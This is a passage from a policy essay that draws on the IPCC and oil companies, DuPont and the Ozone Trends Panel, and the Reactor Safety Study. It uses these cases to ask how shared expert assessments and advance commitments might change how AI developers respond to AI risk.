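The adversarial collaboration is the closest existing test of whether argument and shared evidence can lead people to agree about AI risk, but its participants were unlike a developer's leadership. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and most came from outside the companies. It paid them by the hour regardless of what they concluded, and none of them had to delay a product after raising an estimate.

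A company also decides collectively. If five directors all doubt a hazard and decide by majority, new evidence with a 20% chance of persuading each of them independently has a 6% chance of persuading at least three. Evidence with a 70% chance of persuading each director has an 84% chance of persuading a majority. A board is harder to persuade than an individual when the evidence is weak, and easier when it is strong. In practice, directors influence one another, which brings the chance of persuading the board closer to the chance of persuading one person. If the chief executive is dominant, he or she may be the only person who has to be persuaded.

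A company's commercial stake makes it less likely to change its mind, and so does hiring like-minded people. If people change their minds mainly when their peers do, staff at such a company will discount a warning from a rival or an outside panel. Their trust in each other could help when the evidence comes from inside the company, as it did when Anthropic revised its view of its own intrusions.

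Changing what a company does may be easier than changing what its leaders believe. The biological safeguards of 2025 showed that a company can take precautions without settling how large a danger is. Some of the sceptics reasoned similarly. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1% or 25%.

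## The IPCC and the oil companies

Lawsuits and archives, rather than forecasting surveys, have revealed what several oil companies knew about climate change and what they told the public. Over the same years, the IPCC became steadily more confident that people were warming the planet. Comparing the two records gives some idea of how a shared assessment can affect companies whose main product causes the hazard.

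### How the IPCC reaches a conclusion

Two UN agencies, one for weather and one for the environment, set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses existing research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments and its observer organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected officers choose unpaid authors from these nominees. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications.

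IPCC authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can sign up as a reviewer, including an oil company employee. Reviewers made 78,007 comments on the 2021 volume, and the IPCC publishes such comments with the authors' replies. Lead authors remain responsible for the text, but if scientists still differ significantly, the IPCC (2024) procedures require review editors to make sure that an annex describes the difference.

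Governments accept the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole (IPCC 2024). They approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them have to agree. In March 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened its message. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, so governments mostly influence what the summary emphasises or leaves out. In exchange, a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Companies have no vote at these meetings, so an oil company could keep disputing a sentence that its own government had accepted.

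IPCC reports also use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, combines the quality of the evidence with the amount of agreement among experts. For example, anyone can have very high confidence that a coin toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. But experts who have never observed an ice sheet collapsing may have low confidence in any estimate, and then they usually give no probability.

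### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

| Year | The IPCC's conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
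| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the main cause of that warming | Over 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None; stated as fact |

The last conclusion is the most certain, but it is weaker than the one before it because it leaves open how much of the warming people caused. The world had warmed by about 1.06°C since the late 19th century, and the IPCC separately gave a best estimate of 1.07°C for the human contribution (likely range 0.8 to 1.3°C), which is practically all of the warming.

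Later accounts can make the early findings sound firmer than they were. Oreskes writes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that the IPCC had found "strong scientific evidence" of a human effect by 1995. The IPCC's own phrase, "the balance of evidence suggests", was more cautious, and a company could fairly have called the question open then.

By 2013 that was much harder. If each term stands for the lowest probability it allows, the odds that people had caused most of the warming rose roughly tenfold, from about 2 to 1 in 2001 to 19 to 1 in 2013. In the earlier example of developers A and B, a result of the same strength moved the sceptic from 1% to only 9%. A company's standard of proof matters too. A board willing to act on a 50% chance had enough evidence in 2001, whereas one that insisted on 95% could wait until 2013.

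### The coalition's primer

Oil companies, coal miners, electric utilities and manufacturers formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. It lasted until 2002. In a 2022 history, the sociologist Brulle found that it monitored and contested the science, commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians. So even if the IPCC had won every scientific argument, the coalition would still have had its argument about the cost of limiting emissions.

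From 1994 to 1996, the coalition devoted 30% of its committee spending to tracking the IPCC, according to *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a history by the Climate Investigations Center, a campaigning research group. The money paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings and summarise the findings. The coalition also got some of its own wording into an IPCC technical paper. At UN climate negotiations in 1996, 45 representatives had ties to the coalition, but only 28 disclosed them.

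In December 1995, weeks after governments had approved the "discernible" sentence, Mobil scientist Lenny Bernstein drafted a primer on climate science for the coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his view that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions, "is well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also examined the work of scientists who blamed natural causes and found the theories unconvincing. Members of the coalition removed both passages before releasing the primer. That same month the coalition's bulletin cited two of the scientists whose work Bernstein had rejected.

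The draft is not quite a confession, because it also listed real uncertainties, and someone can accept that emissions can warm the planet while doubting that anyone has yet detected the effect. The coalition's science committee approved a version that took roughly that position. The missing section on rival theories is more damaging, because the coalition kept promoting arguments that its own expert had told it were weak.

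In 1996 the coalition attacked Ben Santer, who led the writing of the chapter behind the "discernible" sentence. Santer had revised the chapter after the governments' meeting, and the coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, called the allegations "completely unjustified". Edwards and Schneider also defended the panel in *The 1995 IPCC Report* (1997). In an internal document, the coalition advised members to quote the peer-reviewed chapters rather than the summary, which it described as the result of "a government negotiation". Line-by-line approval had committed governments to the finding, but it also gave opponents a reason to call it political.

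### BP changes sides

On 19 May 1997, Browne, the head of BP, broke with the industry's position in a lecture at Stanford University. In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) accepted that there was an effective consensus that humans had a discernible influence on the climate, and repeated the IPCC's forecasts of 1 to 3.5°C of warming and 15 to 95 centimetres of sea-level rise over the next century. He did not think the science was settled, but argued that companies should consider policy "when the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof, and said that BP had reached that point. In *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*, Murray (2022) reports that the speech shocked the rest of the industry.

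Browne's promises addressed only part of the problem he had described. He planned to monitor and control the emissions from BP's own operations, which by his figures were about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 95 million tonnes released when the fuel it sold was included. He also promised to expand BP's solar business to $1 billion in sales within a decade, but told the audience that alternative energy would add to oil and gas, not replace them. BP later set a target of cutting its operational emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and announced that it had met the target about eight years early, but it also kept looking for oil.

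BP came to agree publicly with the IPCC that the hazard existed, and it accepted the IPCC's range of estimates for the hazard's size. It agreed only partly with environmentalists about what to do.

BP left the coalition in 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ). The Climate Investigations Center counts nine corporations that left between 1996 and 2000, five of them oil companies. Ford left in 1999, which the coalition blamed on misinformation from fringe environmentalists. In a report two years later, Ford wrote that it had once questioned the science and that in the late 1990s "we started listening".

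### What Exxon's scientists had projected

Exxon held out longer. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in January 2023, compared the company's forecasts with what had happened since. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

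They tested each projection in two ways. The simpler test compares the projected rise in temperature per decade with the measured rise. The other allows for the fact that a modeller can understand the climate well and still guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn. It divides the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

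implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ change in forcing

For carbon dioxide, the change in forcing is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final concentration to the initial one. Suppose a modeller expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 440 parts per million and cause 0.82°C of warming, but it rose only to 410 and the world warmed by 0.60°C. The warming forecast was more than a third too high, but the modeller had the physics right. The forcing was 1.38 watts per square metre in the forecast and 1.00 in reality, so the forecast and the actual warming both imply about 2.2°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

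Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was within the statistical uncertainty.

| Measure | Exxon's projections | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% (72% for Exxon's own models) | 69% |
| Average skill, allowing for forcing | 67% (75% for Exxon's own models) | 69% |
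| Accurate projections | 10 of 16 on the simpler test, 12 of 16 on the other | Not compared |

A skill score of 67% means the projection's error was about a third of the error from assuming no warming. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained, 10 of 12 were accurate on the simpler test, which gives the upper end of their overall range of 63% to 83%. Company scientists had also estimated, mostly in internal reports, that the human effect would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced its detection in 1995.

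Exxon's executives told the public that climate predictions were unreliable. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". Inside the company, scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as academics did, and never so much that human-caused warming could have been zero.

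Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the projections would prove accurate, so the fair criticism is that executives denied a danger their scientists considered probable. The study's five most recent sources were published papers, so the company did not keep all this science secret. Two of the study's three researchers disclosed that they had provided expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check the calculations, which anyone can do because the archived documents are public.

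Some company scientists helped write the IPCC's reports. Haroon Kheshgi of Exxon, who produced several of the projections, was a lead author of the carbon cycle chapter in the 2001 report. In 2005 Raymond said on television that many scientists disagreed with the IPCC. Bernstein, by then a consultant, wrote a critical review of the 2001 report for the American Petroleum Institute and later helped lead the chapter on industry in the 2007 report. Levy observed in *U.S. Business Strategies and Climate Change* that industry took a growing part in the IPCC even while some business groups cast doubt on its science.

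This weakens the idea that a company will find a hazard harder to deny once its own scientists have signed a finding. Raymond could contradict Kheshgi's chapter because few people outside the field knew that an Exxon employee had helped write it. The contradiction hurt Exxon only after journalists published the internal documents in 2015 and cities and states began to sue.

### Why the companies diverged

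Differences in scientific knowledge cannot explain why BP and Exxon diverged. Both could read the same IPCC reports, and Exxon's scientists were among the best informed in the industry. Ford's explanation has the same weakness, since Supran and colleagues note that Ford had known about the problem since at least the 1970s. A better explanation is that the IPCC turned what the companies knew into common knowledge. Once a company's customers, employees and government had all heard the same conclusion, public denial became more embarrassing, even if nobody inside the company had learned anything new. In internal discussions, an association of foreign carmakers worried that people thought the coalition denied any scientific basis for global warming, and it considered joining a more moderate group.

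National politics explains more of the difference. Skjærseth and Skodvin (2003), in *Climate change and the oil industry*, compared ExxonMobil, Shell and Statoil and gave more weight to the politics of their home countries than to differences between the companies. Browne spoke 18 days after Tony Blair was elected British prime minister. According to DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for* (2015), Peter Walters, a former head of BP, suspected that Browne's closeness to Blair was the real motive, although Walters also rejected the science. But nationality cannot fully explain the difference, because Ford and other American companies left the coalition too.

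The companies' expectations about regulation also mattered. Seven months after the speech, governments were due to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which would limit emissions. A company that expected a treaty had good reason to help design it, and Browne said he preferred market-based measures and was already working on an emissions trading system. Exxon had more reason to think it could avoid regulation. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, State Department officials wrote in a briefing that his decision was based partly on the coalition's input.

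BP also had commercial reasons to be first. It already held 10% of the world solar market, and a reputation for responsibility might help it win customers, staff and government goodwill. Levy and Egan treat conflict and accommodation as alternative strategies in *A neo-Gramscian approach to corporate political strategy*. A company that accepts part of its critics' case can gain a say in the remedy and protect its core business. BP's combination of solar panels and continued oil exploration fits that description well.

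Levy and Kolk (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change*, found that local conditions shaped the oil companies' first reactions, but that pressure towards a common position grew as the issue matured. The companies did move towards a common position, but slowly. Exxon's Rex Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, yet four years later he was still questioning what mainly drove the climate. Exxon's leadership could thus support a climate policy in principle before it fully accepted the science behind it.

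The IPCC probably affected the timing of BP's change more than its direction. Browne needed a respectable authority to cite, and the 1995 report gave him one just as politics and business strategy made the change attractive. An essay in Asterisk disputes the belief that industry-funded doubt was the main obstacle to climate policy, and argues that uncertainty is itself a reason to cut emissions. Browne reasoned similarly. The coalition's emphasis on uncertainty could delay action only among people who wanted proof before acting.

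### Does consensus understate danger?

Companies accused the IPCC of alarmism, but some scholars think it understates the dangers. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argue that scientists value restraint, and so hesitate to make alarming predictions even when the evidence supports them. Their examples include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

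For example, the highest sea level rise that the IPCC projected for the coming century was 95 centimetres in 1995, 88 in 2001 and 59 in 2007. The danger had not shrunk by 2007, but the panel could not agree on how to model rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, so it left most of that effect out of the figures. The panel explained the omission in the report, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case.

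*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examines assessments of acid rain, ozone and ice sheets. It finds that experts feel pressure to speak with one voice because they fear that visible disagreement will make them look ignorant. A group that wants unanimity tends to settle on what its most cautious members will accept. The book recommends that assessors describe their disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. It does not independently confirm the 2013 paper, since Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Keynyn Brysse worked on both.

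The climate scientist Alexis Berg disputed a similar argument in a review for Science Feedback, saying that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The independent models in Supran and colleagues' comparison support Berg on average temperature. The evidence of understatement is more convincing for ice and sea level, where the physics is harder and the worst outcomes are more extreme. The IPCC has also exaggerated, wrongly stating in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The resulting scandal led to an outside review of its procedures. The low sea-level figure caused no comparable scandal, and this difference gives authors another reason to be cautious.

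After that review, the IPCC (2011) adopted new procedures, including changes to expert review and to the sessions that approve summaries. These changes came before Brysse's paper and dealt mainly with quality and transparency. The more relevant change came in 2021, when the IPCC discussed outcomes that are unlikely or hard to quantify but would be very damaging. It warned, with low confidence, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. This is close to what the critics had asked for, though it does not prove that the IPCC was responding to them.

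### Where AI differs

The IPCC takes about six years to produce an assessment, and it took 26 years to go from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal". AI develops too quickly for that schedule. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. At that rate, the length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The AI assessments modelled on the IPCC come out more often, but this leaves less time to settle disagreements. A panel that waited for unanimity might therefore understate fast-moving dangers even more than the IPCC understated sea-level rise.

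Outsiders also have less access to evidence about AI than they had about the climate. Exxon's silence kept little climate science from the public, because academics could measure the same atmosphere and reached almost the same projections. AI developers control much of the evidence about their own systems, so if one publicly denied a hazard that its staff had found, outsiders might have no equivalent study.

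Most IPCC authors work for universities and public research institutes, but many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for its developers. Kheshgi's case shows that including such people on a panel does not guarantee their employers' agreement. Bernstein's primer shows the risk of relying on internal experts alone. He gave the coalition an accurate account of the science, its members cut the inconvenient parts, and a lawsuit made the draft public fourteen years later.

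## The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

Exxon's chief executive kept disputing climate science after one of the company's own researchers had helped write an IPCC report. By contrast, the American chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), responded to an assessment in March 1988 by announcing that it would stop making them. Nine days earlier, an international panel had reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere.

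### A promise with a condition

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronics and propel aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

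DuPont asked American politicians to wait two or three years for more research, which it helped to fund. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

The evidence then shifted back and forth for a decade. After the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate CFCs in products other than aerosols. By 1983 the Academy had lowered its estimate to 2–4%, and DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no one had predicted.

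DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production in September 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. The treaty froze production at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998, according to the Clinton White House. Negotiators agreed to these limits while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole.

### Thirty-one days in 1988

On 22 February 1988 three US senators challenged DuPont to keep its old promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise in his reply on 4 March but wrote that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March (Reagan Library, 1988), and the Ozone Trends Panel released its findings the next day. Heckert wrote to the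 senators again on 24 March, calling the findings "important new information" and saying DuPont would work towards a total phase-out.

DuPont had calculated that under the Protocol the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if the cuts took effect in five years instead of ten (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The company hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years but gave no date for ending production. By contrast, fifteen makers of foam food containers agreed in April to switch to safer chemicals by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

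### What the panel did differently

NASA and four other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986. It examined two claims from the previous year, one of extreme ozone loss over Antarctica and the other, based on satellite data, suggesting that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year. Parson (2003) also discusses these claims in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer*.

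Most earlier reviews had summarised published papers. This time more than 100 scientists helped re-analyse nearly all the original measurements, as Watson, Albritton and colleagues explain in their *Introduction* to the panel's report. They found that the satellite claim was wrong because a part called a diffuser plate had degraded in orbit, and earlier analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how fast. When the panel adjusted the satellite record to match ground instruments, the loss between 1978 and 1985 was 2–3%, less than half the original claim. A decline in the sun's activity probably explained some of that loss.

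Earlier studies of the ground records had made the opposite error, missing a real loss. Neil Harris, then Rowland's doctoral student, analysed these records for the panel and described the work in the American Institute of Physics' *Neil Harris* (2009). He began with measurements from Arosa in Switzerland, which go back to 1926. For each calendar month, he compared the average before 1970 with the average afterwards, and found the loss was concentrated in winter. Earlier studies had looked for a single year-round trend, using a method that gave winter months less weight because ozone varies more then.

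Suppose, for example, that ozone falls by 4% in each of four winter months and by 1% in each of the other eight. The average loss is 2%. If an analyst gives each winter month a quarter of the weight of each other month, the estimate drops to 1.3% and obscures the large winter loss.

The panel found that ozone between latitudes 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% from 1969 to 1986, with winter losses of 2.3–6.2%. Models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8–2.0% for roughly the same region. More than half the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared in spring, which the panel attributed mainly to man-made chlorine. It was less certain about the cause in the north, concluding that CFCs and other gases might explain the loss "wholly, or in part".

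Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, was the panel's only member from industry. Harris remembered him as one of the people whose questions moved the discussion forward. NASA's scientists came to the first meeting confident in their satellite, but when a government specialist explained how he had calibrated the ground instruments, they were worried enough to check and found the fault. McFarland therefore knew that the panel had rejected an exaggerated claim as well as finding a hidden loss. He worked on the chapter led by Rowland, whose theory was at stake, so neither side could easily complain that the other had written it alone.

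When the findings came out, McFarland and his colleague Joe Steed advised the head of DuPont's CFC division that almost all CFC production would have to end for the stratosphere to recover. Senior managers agreed within a week. Exxon also had a scientist on an international assessment, but DuPont's scientist advised the people who made the decision. DuPont had nylon, Lycra and many other products to sell, whereas oil and gas were Exxon's main business.

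### Science or profit

Heckert later said DuPont acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that during the week of the decision nobody had discussed its financial effects. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company's economic interests explain much more than these accounts suggest.

CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers had turned against aerosols in the 1970s, which left producers with too much capacity, and prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on regulation. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*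 (Falkner 2005), DuPont restarted its research on substitutes in 1986, before governments signed the Protocol, and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988.

The company also had reason to expect American rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to follow up its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the settlement required a decision on domestic production. Rules that applied only in the United States would have helped DuPont's European competitors, so a treaty was better for the company.

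This account explains DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 well, but the timing of the phase-out less well. Substitutes looked just as profitable on 4 March 1988 as on 24 March, and Heckert could have agreed to the senators' request and taken the credit. DuPont also had commercial reasons to go slowly. It had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, and its customers owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. The Senate vote on 14 March made the treaty more secure, but the panel's report was the more important change, because the treaty required only a 50% cut.

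Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, explains the timing better. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials, which he calls an "epistemic community", influenced both DuPont and the US government, and that their decisions then changed the situation for other companies and countries. McFarland's role fits this description. But scientists had been warning about CFCs since 1974, and their influence alone does not explain why DuPont moved before its European competitors, who could read the same research. The European companies still had a large aerosol market to protect.

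Two other explanations for DuPont's decision to give up CFCs are weak. Its patents expired in the 1940s, according to the timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), which undercuts some observers' suspicion that the company acted because they were running out. Smith also found too much continuity in DuPont's management for new leaders to explain the change.

Science and profit are compatible explanations because a scientific finding can change what is profitable. Suppose factories for a substitute cost 100 units and bring in 250 if governments ban the old product, but nothing otherwise. Building them makes financial sense only if the chance of a ban is above 40%. A report that raises the chance from 30% to 70% would change the decision of a board that cares only about money. DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would lead to faster regulation. Six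 months later, EPA head Lee Thomas cited the panel when he called for cuts beyond the Protocol (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)).

Bedsole's testimony may also be true, since managers who had worked out the commercial case in 1986 had little need to discuss it again. Most likely, DuPont's business position made a phase-out acceptable and the panel determined its timing. The same thing happened in 1991, when the company had even more to gain from selling substitutes. After a new UN assessment found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved up its date for ending CFC production to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

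### Which uses could end, and when

DuPont's announcement did not identify a substitute for refrigerator makers to use. In August 1988, CFC users worried that no alternative was as efficient and durable as the existing chemicals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Two studies by outsiders had concluded in 1979 that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% or 50%, however much it was willing to pay. People who thought larger cuts were possible lacked the technical knowledge to prove it.

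The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. Organisers began assembling four panels in late 1988, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the technology panel worked. The panel had a separate group for each main type of use, such as refrigeration, solvents, foams and aerosols. The members, mostly engineers from companies that used the chemicals, examined one application at a time and judged what could replace CFCs and how soon. The organisers excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted the producers.

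Companies sent some of their best engineers because the treaty already required a 50% cut and they needed help to meet it. The panel gave them protection from competition law, so rivals could work on the problem together. The companies also learned which new products their customers and suppliers were likely to want. To limit bias, the organisers chose people who understood the same technology but had different commercial interests. A company selling a substitute might exaggerate how well it worked, but the companies that would have to buy it could challenge the claim.

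The panel judged which uses could end and when, and negotiators could write those judgements into a treaty. In 1989 the head of the UN Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, told them that the most important conclusion from all four panels was that the Protocol needed strengthening (UNEP's *Final Report*). In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund to help developing countries. The engineers also took solutions back to their own industries, which often cut their use of the chemicals faster than the rules required. Parson credits this process with much of the treaty's success, including a 95% reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals within 15 years. DuPont made its decision months before the panel existed, so the process cannot explain it.

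Thirteen CFC producers also cooperated by pooling their tests of whether substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment, while competing fiercely to sell those substitutes. The Singapore Consensus expresses hope for a similar division between shared safety research and commercial competition in AI. Falkner also describes a drawback of relying on industry for solutions. American and European officials wanted replacements quickly, and they largely ignored warnings about two families of chemicals that the producers favoured: HCFCs, which still destroy some ozone, and HFCs, which warm the climate. DuPont expanded its production of HCFCs while its British rival ICI moved faster into HFCs, and American and European negotiators came to disagree about how soon to restrict HCFCs.

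A technology panel for AI could ask similarly specific questions, such as which kinds of agents companies can monitor reliably and when they could monitor other kinds. But Parson found that companies contributed little when they thought they could block further controls. The ozone technology panel started work after governments had agreed on binding cuts. AI developers face no comparable limit on automated research, so they have less reason to lend their best engineers to a panel that might recommend one.

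### Saying in advance what would count

DuPont's promise gave the senators a way to hold the company to its own standard. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, but when they visited several senators on 24 March to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

An advance commitment of this kind makes public which test would change a developer's plans, so the developer cannot easily call that test artificial afterwards. DuPont also let McFarland join the panel before anyone knew the results of the re-analysis, which made it awkward for the company to reject the method later.

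But the promise was vague enough to let DuPont keep producing CFCs for 13 years. The company could decide what counted as credible research or a significant threat. In 1979 it objected that nobody had detected any ozone loss, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. This suggests DuPont wanted measurements rather than predictions. Yet it did not commit to a phase-out after the discovery of the Antarctic hole in 1985, or after aircraft measurements in 1987 linked the hole to chlorine.

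The table compares DuPont's promise with a stricter one that it could have made.

| Question | DuPont's promise | A stricter promise |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence counts? | "Credible research" | A re-analysis of the measurements by an international panel |
| How much harm? | "A significant threat" | An average loss above 1% over populated regions, after allowing for natural changes |
| Who decides? | Not stated | The panel |
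| What follows? | An end to production | An end to production within ten years |

The panel's estimate of 1.7–3.0% would have met this condition without any argument about the word "significant". Harris thought previous researchers could probably have detected the loss if they had looked for seasonal trends, so an earlier re-analysis might also have met the condition.

Waiting for measured harm was also risky because CFCs last so long. In the early 1970s James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, so ending production could not quickly undo the damage. One solution is to promise a modest response to a credible prediction and a stronger one to a measurement. DuPont did roughly this without planning to. It supported a limit on production in 1986 because of its models' predictions, and a phase-out in 1988 because of the panel's measurements.

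AI developers already make some commitments of this kind, such as the rules that led to the biological safeguards of 2025. Commitments about misalignment could be equally specific, naming the test, the failure rate that would trigger a response and the outside group that would judge the result. The developer would also have to choose a response it could afford. DuPont could promise to give up CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes. An AI developer with no safer substitute is more likely to keep a promise to delay a release or restrict what its agents can access than a promise to stop building models.

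## The Reactor Safety Study, Three Mile Island and shared nuclear accident analysis

The Ozone Trends Panel could measure damage that had already happened. In the early 1970s, no American commercial reactor had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so the government paid for a calculation of the danger. A serious accident in 1979 gave engineers something to compare the calculation with, and the owners of nuclear plants then built a system for learning from one another's minor failures.

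### Calculating an accident that has not happened

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972 to help it advise Congress on a law about the industry's liability. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, who was involved, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over, and it published the results in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

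Rasmussen's team concentrated on ways the fuel could melt, because only melted fuel could release very large amounts of radioactivity. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. If a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, cooling water escapes and emergency pumps have to replace it. If the pumps fail too, the fuel melts.

The team used two kinds of diagram to estimate how often this would happen. An event tree starts with the first failure and works forward, branching each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. A simple case with invented numbers takes three steps:

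1. Records suggest that a small leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).
2. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps break or if operators turn it off by mistake. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. Operators make the mistake one time in 100. The total chance of failure is about 1.01%.
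3. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.0101 gives about 0.00001, or one melted core in 100,000 reactor-years.

Without the operators' mistake, the answer would be one in 10 million. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the human error rate, which is much harder to measure than the reliability of a pump. Engineers can also go wrong by treating the pumps' failures as independent when a fire or a bad repair could disable both at once. If such a common cause occurs once in 1,000 attempts to start the pumps, the chance of losing both is 11 times as high as in step 2.

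Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the total risk. Small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about, and could have the same consequences. But the executive summary, which far more people read, emphasised comparisons with everyday dangers. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

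### A review by people with opposing views

Critics attacked the comparisons, the data and the limited outside review. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in July 1977 the agency appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. They included Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist. After a year's work they published a joint report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

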